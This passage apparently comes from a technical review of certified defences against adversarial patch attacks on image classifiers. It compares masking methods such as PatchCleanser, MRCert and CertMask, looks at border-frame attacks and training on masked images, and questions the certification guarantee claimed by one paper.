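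A three-pixel mask hides about 5% of a 224×224 image. Work by Zając and colleagues suggests that this would reduce accuracy only modestly. They found that a four-pixel black frame lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, even though the network had not trained with it. However, their frames surrounded the photograph instead of hiding part of it.

To defend against either a frame or a square patch, the defender could add the frame-shaped mask to the 36 square masks. Certification would then take 703 predictions instead of 666, and the network would also have to recognise pictures with both the border and a square hidden. An attacker who used a frame and a patch together would still evade this set, because no single mask would cover both. Blanking the border first and then applying double masking would defend against that attack too.

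The defender still has to choose the border's width in advance. A frame one pixel wider than the mask remains partly visible to the classifier, and an attacker making faint changes near the edge can make them further in. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating the size or shape of a patch undermines their defence. Overestimating it is safer but lowers certified accuracy.

### Training on occluded images

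Masking defences need a network that recognises a picture when part of it is missing. According to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), PatchCleanser trains its network with Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image.

Training on masked images can have a large effect. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to traffic-sign classifiers, with patches covering 2.4% of the image, and compared normally trained networks with ones trained on masked images.

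| Network | Certified, normal training | Certified, training with masks | Accuracy under a real patch, normal training | Accuracy under a real patch, training with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide CNN | 1.7% | 53.5% | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 60.0% | 74.6% | 85.7% |

With normal training, accuracy under a real patch was slightly lower with the defence than without it, because the network misclassified the masked images. Clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points after training with masks. The study trained each network only once and used 2,000 test images. The patches were designed for the undefended network, so accuracy under a real patch could be lower if the attacker knew about the defence. The certified figures do not depend on how the attacker makes the patch.

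Gao and colleagues found that training a network to tolerate random transformations made attacks easier. But masks remove the attacker's pixels, so a network that tolerates them can be certified on more images. Training on pictures with blanked borders should help against frames in the same way. It would also reduce the risk that the network treats the blank border as a sign of some class, as the skin-lesion networks did with dark corners.

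### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

PatchCleanser remains a standard point of comparison. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts it to classifiers that give an image several labels, calls it the state-of-the-art certified patch defence for single-label classifiers. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three newer methods: PatchCURE, a more efficient relative of PatchCleanser; VOT, which uses smoothing; and its own method. The table gives ImageNet results for a square patch covering about 2% of the image.

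| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |

MRCert scores lower partly because it offers a stronger guarantee. PatchCleanser certifies clean test images whose labels are known, but an image given to a deployed classifier may already contain a patch. MRCert uses up to four masks to certify such images too. In a test with 16×16 patches, it correctly certified 35.1% of the images whose patches had fooled the undefended network, while PatchCURE certified none.

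*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure of 75.5% certified accuracy against a 2% square, with 84.5% clean accuracy. The defence uses one round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority class.

This rule does not seem to guarantee the correct answer. For a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks used in the test, the paper's formula gives 1,176 masked images, only six of which are certain to hide the patch. If the attacker fools all but one of the others, the correct class appears only seven times, and the defence returns the majority's wrong answer. The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch but not that the voting rule recovers the label, so the 75.5% is not yet a reliable record.

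None of these comparisons includes a frame. Zhou and colleagues assume a single connected square, and Lyu and colleagues a solid rectangle of known size. A test against frames would need to report accuracy with the border blanked at several widths, and how much accuracy drops for images whose objects lie near the edge.
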